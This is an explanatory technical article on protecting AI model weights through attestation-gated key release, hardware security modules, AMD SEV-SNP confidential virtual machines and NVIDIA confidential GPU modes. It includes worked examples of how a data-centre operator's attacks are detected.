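# Attestation-gated key release and FIPS 140-2 hardware security modules for protecting AI model weights

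## Why does protecting model weights come down to protecting a key?

Attestation-gated key release keeps an AI model's weights secret on computers that somebody else controls. The model's owner encrypts the weights and distributes the encrypted file but withholds the key. A key service, which stores keys and controls their use, sends the key only to a machine that has first proved which hardware and software it runs, using measurements signed by the hardware. The key service usually relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and does cryptographic work inside a protected boundary. HSM makers often advertise a Level 3 certificate under FIPS 140-2, a United States government standard for cryptographic equipment.

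A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Running the model, or inference, means putting a user's text through a long series of matrix multiplications in which the weights are the fixed factors. Anyone who copies the weights therefore needs little else to run the model without the developer's help and outside its usage rules. For example, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the published weights of an 8-billion-parameter Meta model on their own software. A thief also needs the architecture, which is the order and layout of the multiplications, so *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats weights and architecture as one secret.

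Suppose a developer places a one-trillion-parameter model in a data centre run by another company. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 10^12 bytes, or 1 TB, which fits on a single solid-state drive.

Those weights need protection in three states: in storage on disks and in backups, in transit from the developer to the data centre or from a disk to the machine that will run them, and in use while the processors multiply by them. Ordinary encryption protects them in storage and in transit, because a stolen disk or a tapped cable yields only ciphertext, but protecting them in use is harder.

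### Two keys and fifteen pieces

The usual way to encrypt a large file is envelope encryption, which takes two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. In symbols:

- encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
- wrapped data key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

The owner then deletes the plaintext data key and can store the wrapped one beside the encrypted weights. To read the weights, a machine sends the wrapped data key to the service that holds the wrapping key, gets the plaintext data key back and uses it to decrypt the file. The wrapping key can itself be encrypted under a third key, but as AWS notes in its documentation, the chain has to end in one key that stays in plaintext. The HSM keeps that last key safe.

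A 256-bit data key is 32 bytes long, and the weights of our trillion-parameter model are about 31 billion times larger. Once the weights are encrypted, the owner can guard the key instead of guarding 1 TB of data wherever it goes. This is mostly a good trade, because the key can stay in one well-defended device and has 2^256 possible values, far too many to guess. But the key is also easy to smuggle out, since a person could copy it onto a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters, and an attacker who already has the encrypted file needs nothing else to decrypt the weights.

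Envelope encryption also lets the owner change who may open the file by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key under a new wrapping key, not the terabyte of weights. But if the data key itself has leaked, the owner has to re-encrypt the weights under a new one, and anyone with the leaked key can still decrypt old copies of the ciphertext.

The standard cipher for the weights themselves is AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM). It encrypts the data and computes a tag, a short checksum that exposes any later change to the ciphertext. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the specification from the US standards institute NIST, limits the plaintext of one call to 2^39 − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB. A one-terabyte file must therefore be encrypted in at least 15 pieces.

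The limit comes from AES-GCM's counter. The cipher encrypts a series of counter values and uses each result to mask 16 bytes of data. The part of each value that counts up is 32 bits long, so after about 2^32 steps it would wrap around and the masks would repeat.

Each piece must also have its own nonce, a value that the owner uses only once under a given key, to avoid repeating masks. The key and nonce together determine the masks, so if two pieces shared both, anyone could combine their ciphertexts to cancel the masks, leaving the two stretches of weights mixed only with each other. Dworkin warns that a single repeat can also let an attacker forge messages, and calls the rule against repeats "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". He allows at most a 1 in 2^32 chance that a repeat ever happens.

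With 15 pieces, the owner can easily keep the nonces unique by numbering the pieces. The nonces and tags for the whole terabyte take up 420 bytes, using the 96-bit nonces that Dworkin recommends and full-length 128-bit tags. It also makes sense to include each piece's number in the tag calculation, which AES-GCM permits for data that needs no secrecy, so that swapping two pieces would be detected. A real deployment would probably cut the file into many more pieces so that many processors could decrypt it at once. NIST announced in March 2024 that it would revise the specification, and has since asked for comments on variants for today's highest-throughput uses, so the exact limit may change, but the need for unique nonces is unlikely to.

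Protecting the key is enough only if the encrypted copy of the weights is the only copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat the protection, and that a model produced by ordinary training exists unencrypted in the owner's storage before it is encrypted for deployment. For the most dangerous models, they suggest destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards. If the owner doesn't, or forgets a copy on a training cluster, an attacker who reaches that copy doesn't need the key.

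### Why the HSM holds the key and not the model

An HSM generates keys, stores them and uses them on command. An application sends it data or a wrapped key, and the HSM does the cryptography internally and returns the result, keeping its own key inside. Many HSMs detect attempts to open the casing, and some then erase their keys. A cloud key service puts software in front of a group of HSMs to authenticate callers and apply the key owner's rules. In AWS's service, for example, the top-level keys never leave the HSMs unencrypted, so customers must call the service to use them.

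An HSM is far too small to hold the model itself. According to the product sheet for Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, a widely sold HSM for data centres, the top version has up to 64 MB of memory and the appliance draws at most 100 watts. Storing 1 TB of weights would take more than 15,000 of them. The device can run custom code that its owner writes, but it could not practically run a trillion-parameter model with so little memory and power.

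Encrypting the weights inside an HSM isn't practical either. According to AWS's *Encrypt* documentation, a direct call to its service can encrypt at most 4 KB, so our file would need about 250 million calls. Microsoft advises customers with large amounts of data to keep only the wrapping key in its managed HSM and use it to wrap lower-level keys. The hardware is easily fast enough for this, since loading our model onto a machine takes one unwrapping and Microsoft measured about 2,200 per second on one instance with 256-bit AES keys.

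The wrapping key stays in the HSM, which uses it to unwrap the data key that decrypts the weights. The key service then sends the data key to the machine that will run the model. After that, the HSM cannot protect the data key, whatever certification the HSM has.

### Why the weights must be in plaintext to run

The receiving machine needs the data key because it must decrypt the weights before it can multiply with them. In theory, homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate on ciphertext and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the secret key can read. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

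Researchers have made running language models on encrypted data much faster, but it is still far too slow to be practical. Fan and colleagues processed a prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) with Llama 3 8B in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, spread a prompt of the same length over eight GPUs and took between 21.6 and 41.2 seconds, depending on the type of GPU. Those times cover only reading the prompt. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, report that one H100 took 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and then 544 seconds to generate each token. At that rate, generating a hundred-token answer takes about fifteen hours. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, while the model in our example has some 8,000 times as many.

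A bigger objection than speed is that these systems hide the user's prompt from the server but not the weights. Fan and colleagues keep the weights in plaintext on the server and state explicitly that they do not try to protect them. Encrypting the weights as well would turn most of the multiplications into products of two encrypted numbers, which take more computation than products of an encrypted number and a plain one. It would also leave each reply encrypted under the key that protects the weights, so the model owner would have to help decrypt it.

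Secure multi-party computation comes closer to meeting this need. It splits secrets among several computers so that none of them holds the whole. Fan and colleagues cite such systems that protect both the prompt and the model, including one that runs a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But the computers have to exchange large volumes of data for every token, which is a heavy burden for a commercial service, and the protection can depend on their operators not colluding.

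The weights have to be in plaintext somewhere, so the remaining option is to control where. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's own operating system and administrators. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, even the operating system's kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, the usual debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce the signed proof of what it is running that a key service requires. The TEE is often a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory, called a confidential virtual machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, calls this protection of data in use "confidential computing".

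Without a TEE, even the best HSM would only delay theft of the weights. An administrator in the data centre could wait for the machine to receive the data key and decrypt the weights, then read them out of memory. With a TEE, that administrator should see only ciphertext, though this is not guaranteed. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write that trusted computing aims to prevent leaks and tampering, "although with important provisos".

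### Who is hiding what from whom

Three parties are involved in that data centre. The model owner wants to keep the weights from everyone else. The operator has physical possession of the machines and administrator rights over them, which makes it the party best placed to take the weights. The user sends prompts and wants neither of the others to read them or the answers.

Even if the operator is honest, an intruder who takes over its systems has the same powers as the operator, and so does a single bribed employee. Confidential computing therefore assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. The operator may be a cloud company, a customer running the model on its own premises, or the owner itself. In the last case, the owner is guarding against its own staff and intruders.

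The operator wants to host the model and assure the owner and the user that it cannot see the weights or the prompts. It also has its own worries, because it can't inspect the sealed program while the program runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider who should build that program, and propose opening the source code to all the parties so that each can check that the finished program matches it. Without that check, the operator and the user cannot be sure that a program built by the owner doesn't pass prompts back to the owner, and the owner cannot be sure that one built by the operator doesn't leak the weights.

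A system can hide the prompts without hiding the weights, or the weights without hiding the prompts. To protect the weights in our example, the operator's disks hold 15 encrypted pieces and one wrapped data key, none of which is usable as stored. A TEE starts on one of the machines and sends the key service the wrapped key and proof of what the TEE is running. The service checks the proof, has the HSM unwrap the data key, and returns that key encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE then decrypts the pieces, and the model starts to answer.

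An attacker who wants the 32-byte data key can attack the place where the wrapping key is stored or impersonate the machine meant to receive the data key. These attacks require largely different defences. An HSM that resists all physical tampering can still, without malfunctioning, unwrap the data key for an impostor if the key service sends it a valid request. Anyone assessing such a system therefore has to establish both that the wrapping key is safe where it is stored and that the data key goes only to the right machine.

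## How does a machine prove what it is running before it receives the key?

In a process called attestation, the machine's processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key held inside the chip. The key service releases the data key only if the signature is genuine and the hash matches software the model owner has approved. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value, so a matching hash shows that the machine loaded the approved software.

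*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published it as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. The verifier checks the evidence (the signed measurements), and the relying party decides what to do with the result. The RFC describes a use very close to ours, in which a manufacturer puts an encrypted machine learning model on its customers' devices and its server releases the decryption key to a device that passes the check. In our data centre, the attester is the confidential virtual machine and the chip under it, and the relying party is the key service. The verifier can be part of the key service or a separate service that it trusts.

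### Measuring software before it runs

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which starts the programs. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues note that the bootloader must be unable to change its own recorded hash, because a malicious bootloader could otherwise replace it with the hash of the approved one.

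The hashes therefore go into a measurement register, often in a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value by this rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed value, such as zero, and returns to it only when the machine restarts. Suppose a machine loads firmware F, then kernel K, then a settings file S:

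- r1 = H(0 || H(F))
- r2 = H(r1 || H(K))
- r3 = H(r2 || H(S))

If the operator changes one byte of the kernel, H(K) changes and so does r2. r3 changes too, even if the settings file is the same, because r2 is part of its input. The altered kernel can extend the register further, but it can't remove its own entry, which the bootloader made before the kernel ran. To hide the change, the operator would have to find something to load next that brings the register back to the original r3. With a 256-bit hash function, that takes about 2^256 guesses. Someone who writes both the approved kernel and the malicious one has an easier task, since any two versions with the same hash would do, but finding such a pair still takes about 2^128 attempts.

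A TPM records the hashes that other components send it but inspects nothing itself, so a false hash from the first stage would make the whole record useless. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, the first stage sits in read-only memory, where an attacker cannot easily replace it.

AMD's server processors do the measuring themselves when they start a confidential virtual machine. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the operator's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, asks firmware inside the chip to insert the initial software into the new machine's memory. The firmware extends a launch digest with each page, or block of memory, that it inserts. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, a guide from a company that makes confidential-computing software, gives the rule in simplified form:

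launch digest = H(launch digest || page || page metadata)

After the operator inserts the last page, the firmware finalizes the digest and the machine can start. The operator chooses which pages to insert, but each one changes the digest.

The processor's launch digest covers only what is in memory at launch, which does not include a terabyte of weights stored on disk. Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential virtual machines, covers files on disk with a chain of hashes. The kernel's start-up settings, which are part of the measurement, contain the hash of a configuration file. That file contains a root hash for the disk volume that holds the weights. The root hash is the top of a tree of hashes over all the blocks on the volume, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it. Altering any block would therefore cause a mismatch.

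Tinfoil needs this because it wants to prove to users which model is answering them. In our example, the AES-GCM tags already provide much of this assurance. The owner still has to establish which program will decrypt the weights.

### What the chip signs

The operator runs the host software and the network, so it could send the verifier any launch digest it liked. The chip prevents this by signing a report that contains the digest. On AMD's processors, the firmware derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of four pieces of firmware. The key changes with the firmware, and its certificate shows which versions it belongs to, so a verifier can refuse reports from a version with a known flaw. After an update, the operator can delay the key change to give verifiers time to fetch the new certificate.

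A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Edgeless Systems gives the chain for AMD's reports as follows, with each arrow standing for a signature:

AMD root key → AMD SEV key → chip's key → report

The verifier starts with a trusted copy of AMD's root certificate and checks each signature down to the report, so it doesn't need to know the chip in advance. A cloud company can also load a signing key that AMD derives from a secret AMD keeps for that company. The signature then ties the report to the company rather than to one chip.

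Every later step depends on this signature check. AMD lets the operator turn signing off, in which case the report has zeros where the signature should be. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key service checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker could swap in a malicious image and still pass. Keeping the chip's signing key secret is just as important, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports.

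The signature covers the first 672 bytes of the report, going by the byte range that Edgeless Systems lists. Those bytes include:

- the launch digest
- the policy under which the virtual machine started
- the firmware versions
- a field that the operator fills at launch
- a 64-byte field that the software inside the virtual machine fills when it requests the report

The signature shows that nobody has changed these fields, but some are stronger evidence than others. The launch digest is the chip's own measurement. The operator can put whatever it wants in its own field, so a verifier should treat the contents as the operator's claim unless something else confirms them. The signature doesn't protect anything sent alongside the report, such as a public key, unless the report contains its hash.

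The verifier must also check the policy field, because the same image can start under different policies and give the same launch digest. One bit in the policy permits debugging, and an attacker can monitor a TEE that runs in debug mode. The verifier must refuse a report with this bit set, even if the launch digest is correct. The operator cannot change the bit later, because AMD's firmware fixes the policy for the lifetime of the virtual machine.

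### Tying the report to one request

A genuine report could be old, so the verifier sends the machine a new nonce, which the machine passes to the chip to include in the signed report. Unlike the numbered nonces for the encrypted pieces, this one must be unpredictable, or the operator could collect reports for future nonces in advance.

If the nonce in the report matches, the verifier knows that the chip signed the report after the verifier created the nonce. It also sets a time limit:

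time report checked − time nonce sent < limit

Timestamps would save a round of messages, but they need a clock that both sides trust. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock and would have to rely on an external one, which the operator could set. Another option is to send everyone a new shared value at regular intervals, though an attacker who delays those messages can make old evidence pass as fresh.

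The machine also has to tell the key service how to encrypt its reply. The software in the TEE creates a temporary key pair, keeps the private key in encrypted memory and sends out the public key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt. As the public key travels through the operator's network, the software also puts a hash of it in the 64-byte field of the report:

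report data = H(nonce || temporary public key)

The virtual machine puts a hash of the nonce and public key in the report field because the values themselves wouldn't fit. A 2,048-bit RSA public key alone would take up 256 bytes. According to AMD, a valid signature proves that the field's contents came from the virtual machine that the report describes. When the verifier receives the public key, it computes the same hash and compares it with the one in the report, which checks both the nonce and the key.

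The temporary key is needed even over an encrypted web connection (HTTPS). *KBS Attestation Protocol*, a specification for the key service in the open-source project Confidential Containers, uses HTTPS but doesn't rely on it to keep the secret. HTTPS lets the machine check that it has reached the real key service and not an impostor set up by the operator, but the key service can't use it to check whether the other end of the connection is inside the TEE. The operator could receive the connection in its own program outside the TEE and read whatever arrived. If the service encrypts the data key to the temporary public key, that program gets only ciphertext.

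Tinfoil solves the same problem by binding the connection to the TEE. Software inside the TEE generates the private key for the encrypted connection, and the attestation report identifies the matching public key. If the connection uses a different key, the client sends no data.

### Deciding whether to release the key

The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the values that approved software and firmware should give. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of getting the answer to the relying party:

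- In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport at the border.
- In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for the result, as an employer might check an applicant's qualifications with a university.

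Microsoft uses the passport model in its Azure cloud. The virtual machine sends the chip's report to Microsoft's attestation service and gets back a token, a signed list of findings that is valid for eight hours. It presents the token to the key vault, which compares the findings with the release policy attached to the key. If the findings satisfy the policy, the vault exports the key, encrypted to a temporary public key listed in the token. In this version, the vault's own key leaves the HSM, so the owner has to mark the key as exportable when creating it.

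Confidential Containers follows the background-check model. According to Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, the relying party passes the machine's evidence to an attestation service and applies its own policy to the result. If the machine qualifies, the relying party fetches the secret from the key management service and sends it to the machine.

The passport model saves repeated checks, but a token can become out of date. If the verifier stops approving an image, a token it issued for that image an hour earlier remains valid for another seven hours. A thief who copies the token gains little, since the vault will encrypt the key only to the public key named in it. The background-check model lets the key service require a new check for every release, but the *KBS Attestation Protocol* lets a machine reuse a successful check for a limited time, because repeating the whole exchange for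 every secret would be slow.

In both models, the owner's security depends on the verifier, because an attacker who took it over could make it approve anything. The relying party can ask the verifier to attest its own software first, but the owner then has to trust whoever checks that attestation.

### What the release policy must demand

A release policy can allow a machine to receive the key without checking which program it is running. Microsoft's sample policy requires that Microsoft's attestation service issued the token, that the machine is an AMD confidential virtual machine, and that it meets Microsoft's compliance rules for such machines. It sets no condition on the launch measurement, although the token contains it. The vault separately requires that the virtual machine's cloud identity has permission to request the key, but that identity doesn't show which program the machine is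 running. This policy is fine for a demonstration, but for our trillion-parameter model, an attacker who could start a compliant machine under the right identity could run a program that copies the weights. The owner would need to add conditions on the measured software.

An owner who checks only the software could release the key to an attacker's machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. An attacker could buy a genuine AMD server, take it home and start the owner's approved image on it, and the attestation report would be correct in every field. Physical possession also makes further attacks possible, so the owner may want to approve only particular chips in a data centre it trusts.

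NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide to running a proprietary model on someone else's machines, combines these checks. The key service checks both the requester's identity and the verifier's findings. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked certificates, and also checks evidence from the GPU. The key service should refuse requests by default. NVIDIA says that Trustee, the key-release software of Confidential Containers, denies requests from machines that have not presented valid evidence.

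Who supplies the reference values also matters. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register them. This is convenient because the operator knows what firmware its servers run, but if the operator could add any value, it could approve its own malicious image. The model owner should therefore check every value and control who can edit the list.

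### One release and three refusals

In our data centre, a successful release goes like this:

1. The operator starts the owner's approved image as a confidential virtual machine, and the chip computes the launch digest.
2. The virtual machine contacts the key service, and the verifier sends it a new nonce.
3. The software in the virtual machine creates a temporary key pair. It asks the chip for a report containing the hash of the nonce and the public key.
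4. The virtual machine sends the report, the public key and the wrapped data key.
5. The verifier checks the signatures up to AMD's root certificate, recomputes the hash of the nonce and public key, and compares the launch digest, firmware versions and policy with the approved values.
6. The key service applies the release policy and has the HSM unwrap the 32-byte data key. It encrypts the data key to the temporary public key and sends it back.
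7. The virtual machine recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the 15 pieces of the weights, checking the tag on each.

The operator carries all these messages and can copy them, but it sees only a public key, a report that contains no secrets, and two encrypted forms of the data key.

If the operator alters the image so that it writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, the chip still measures the image and signs the report, so the signature is valid and the nonce is fresh. But the launch digest matches none of the reference values, so the verifier rejects the report. If the operator then replaces the digest with the approved one, the signature no longer matches the report, and the verifier still rejects it.

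AMD's firmware can catch some altered images earlier. The hypervisor can pass it a data block containing the expected launch digest, signed by the virtual machine's owner, and the firmware stops the launch if the actual digest differs. But this block is optional and reaches the firmware through the operator, so the model owner still needs the remote check.

In another attempt, the operator saves a report from last week, when the server was running the approved image, and resends it while the server runs something else. Every field is genuine and the launch digest is on the list, but the nonce check fails. The report contains the hash of last week's nonce, which doesn't match the hash the verifier computes with today's nonce.

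Even without the nonce, this replay would usually gain the operator nothing. The key service would encrypt the data key to last week's public key, and the matching private key was lost when that virtual machine shut down. The nonce protects the owner if that private key leaked in the meantime, for example through a bug the attacker found after the report was made.

The operator might instead leave the approved image alone and tamper with the messages. It could let the virtual machine produce a fresh, genuine report, then replace the temporary public key with its own, hoping that the service will encrypt the data key to it. The verifier detects the substitution because it hashes the nonce with the key it received, and the result doesn't match the report data that the chip signed.

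Newer AMD firmware also lets the operator ask the chip directly for a report on the running virtual machine. But when the request comes from the host, the firmware fills the 64-byte field with zeros, so the operator cannot insert a hash of its own key. The operator would have to get the software inside the virtual machine to insert the hash, so the approved program must never request a report containing data that an outsider supplies.

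### What a correct report leaves open

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. The program in the TEE has to read data that comes through the operator's machine, including network replies and model files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads this data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE or extract its memory. For example, the operator could send a malformed reply when the program looks up the key service's internet address. Even if the program then leaked the weights, the attestation report would still be correct, because the program with the bug was the one that had been approved.

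The same is true of everything packed in with the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that flaws in the Linux kernel and in libraries such as PyTorch, which runs neural networks, endanger the TEE. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. Tinfoil uses a small version of Ubuntu Linux with a stripped-down kernel, because GPU workloads need Ubuntu's drivers and packages. Even a small Linux system contains far more code than most model owners could review line by line.

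A check at start-up also cannot detect a later compromise. The launch digest describes the memory before the virtual machine ran its first instruction, so it stays the same even if an attacker takes over the machine a week later. The nonce doesn't help, because it shows when the chip signed the report, not when it took the measurement.

An attacker who takes full control of the virtual machine from inside can do more damage than a single leak. AMD lets the virtual machine request a new report at any time and put any 64 bytes in one field of the report. The attacker could therefore request a report containing the hash of their own public key. The report would have the approved launch digest and a fresh nonce, so the key service would release the data key to the attacker.

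Repeating the check catches some changes. Tinfoil's router, which forwards prompts to the virtual machines that run the models, rechecks each machine periodically and whenever that machine's connection key changes. This should detect a machine that the operator has restarted with different software, but not an intruder in the memory of a running machine. Registers that software can extend after start-up, like those in a TPM, can also record programs that the machine loads later, but they may miss an attacker who hijacks a program already in memory without loading a new one.

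The key service also can't take back the key if a repeat check fails. It can refuse the next request, but the virtual machine already has the data key and the weights in memory. The owner has to rely on the approved program to erase them, or on someone to shut the machine down.

### From a hash back to source code

A launch digest is a few dozen bytes that look random. It's useful to the owner only if someone has reviewed the program's source code and shown that this source produces that digest. The review can establish that the program uses the weights only to run the model and doesn't send them elsewhere. The link between source and digest must also be shown because the machine runs a compiled program, which may not match the source.

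Even if the builder is honest, an intruder could have tampered with the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an extremely fruitful target, because malicious code inserted there ends up inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights. The owner may then unknowingly approve the malicious program's digest, and every machine that runs that program will pass attestation.

A reproducible build removes the need to trust a single builder, because the same source code produces the same file, byte for byte, no matter who builds it. The owner, the operator and an outside auditor can each build the image and compare the result with the published one. A single different byte, perhaps in a timestamp, gives a completely different digest, so every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it into a container and converting the container into the format that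 the TEE loads.

If a fully reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source. This seems to give weaker assurance, because an analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless, while a reproducible build only requires comparing two hashes.

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a model owner can publish the program's source without revealing the model's architecture, because the program is a general-purpose loader and the architecture arrives encrypted with the weights. The two companies advise against putting any secrets in the image, since an attacker could reverse-engineer it even without the source. The source may still reveal how the owner makes its models run fast. In that case, the owner can share it with the operator alone, but users then have to trust the owner and operator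 about what happens to their prompts.

Tinfoil, for example, builds its image from fixed versions of every component and says the result is reproducible byte for byte. For each release, an automated process on GitHub, a site for hosting source code, computes the expected measurements and publishes them in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The user's software then compares the log entry with the report from the running machine. This makes it hard for Tinfoil to secretly run a modified version for one customer, because that version would need its own public entry. However, the log doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the code, and until someone independently rebuilds the image, users have to trust that GitHub's servers built it correctly.

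Reproducible builds also can't detect a compromised compiler if everyone uses the same one, because everyone gets the same malicious file and the comparison succeeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showing that tools for building TEE programs were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone able to tamper with that connection could have replaced the tools.

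An approved image may later turn out to have a security flaw. Patching it gives the image a new digest, so the owner has to review and approve the new version before machines running it can receive the key. The owner also has to remove the old digest from the approved list. Otherwise the operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, can start the old image, get the data key with a valid report, and use the known flaw to take the weights.

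## How do the weights stay hidden on the GPU, and what does that cost?

After a successful key release, the decrypted weights are in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU). A trillion-parameter model runs on GPUs, so the weights must move to chips that the CPU's protection does not cover. NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), including the newer Blackwell generation (such as the B200 and B300). In this mode, the weights travel to the GPU encrypted and stay behind a hardware firewall while the GPU uses them. On Blackwell, this usually reduces throughput by a few per cent with well-tuned software, but the reduction can exceed a third without the tuning.

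### What an ordinary GPU leaves exposed

An older design attaches an ordinary GPU to a confidential virtual machine. The same arrangement works for disks and network cards, which only store or forward data, because the virtual machine can encrypt everything before sending it to them. But a GPU has to multiply by the weights, so it needs them in plaintext in its own memory.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that outside confidential mode, host administrators can freely read and change a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. The paper also cites experiments that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. The operator in our example could therefore copy the terabyte of weights from the GPUs without touching the virtual machine. The CPU's attestation report would still be correct,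 since it describes only the virtual machine.

Researchers tried to close this gap before NVIDIA did. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the GPU's command processor, but its designers could only test it by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. HIX, from 2019, changed the connection to the GPU instead, but Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't stop hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Without support in the GPU itself, the owner has to trust the operator with the weights, however good the CPU's TEE is.

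### From the virtual machine to the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a CPU TEE. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the options, and recommends the newer SEV-SNP on AMD machines because it also guards against tampering with memory.

When the GPU starts in this mode, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a master secret. They derive all their session keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, each for one kind of traffic. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which move large blocks of data in and out of the GPU.

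The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the CPU cannot read the GPU's protected memory. The weights therefore pass through a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both sides can reach and that the operator can reach as well:

1. The program in the virtual machine decrypts a piece of the weights with the data key.
2. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts that piece again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
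3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory.

Both sides count the messages on each channel and use the count in the encryption, so a block that the operator records and resends fails the tag check.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a more direct route, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. This route needs support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and the Linux kernel gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026.

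### Inside the GPU's memory

The weights are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory because, according to *CloakLM* (2026), the GPU reads them on every pass through the model, and encrypting each read would slow it down too much. The GPU instead sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks access from outside. While a program is using the protected region, the GPU's compute units cannot access memory outside it. The GPU also deletes its session keys and wipes the protected memory before the host can access it again.

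Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading the whole 16 MB window through which a host controls an H100, four bytes at a time. About 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value outside confidential mode, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, so outsiders can't confirm that they are harmless.

Speed tests are consistent with GPU memory being unencrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300 and found that confidential mode added 0.1% to the time, though a separate memory test ran about 9% slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but they studied performance and state that they did not audit any security property.

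Someone who could read the memory chips directly would therefore get the weights without any key. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, under dense wiring and protective layers, and Gu and colleagues think that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. Encryption matters more for a CPU's memory modules, which usually plug into sockets on the circuit board and are much easier to reach.

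### When the model needs several GPUs

A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so our model needs at least six. Yin and Wang tested confidential groups of one, two, four and eight GPUs on a B300 server, so the operator would probably use eight. The GPUs split each calculation and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

On Hopper, GPUs send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA's first software for Hopper supported only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four switches to one virtual machine. It left out NVLink encryption to make this mode faster. Each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights, so someone who tapped the links would mostly see intermediate results. However, a loading program that copies weights from one GPU to another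 would expose those too.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the hardware does this at or near the link's full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured a bandwidth loss of 10% to 18% on four B200s.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
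| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Protected GPU memory | Plaintext behind access control | Plaintext behind access control |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted |

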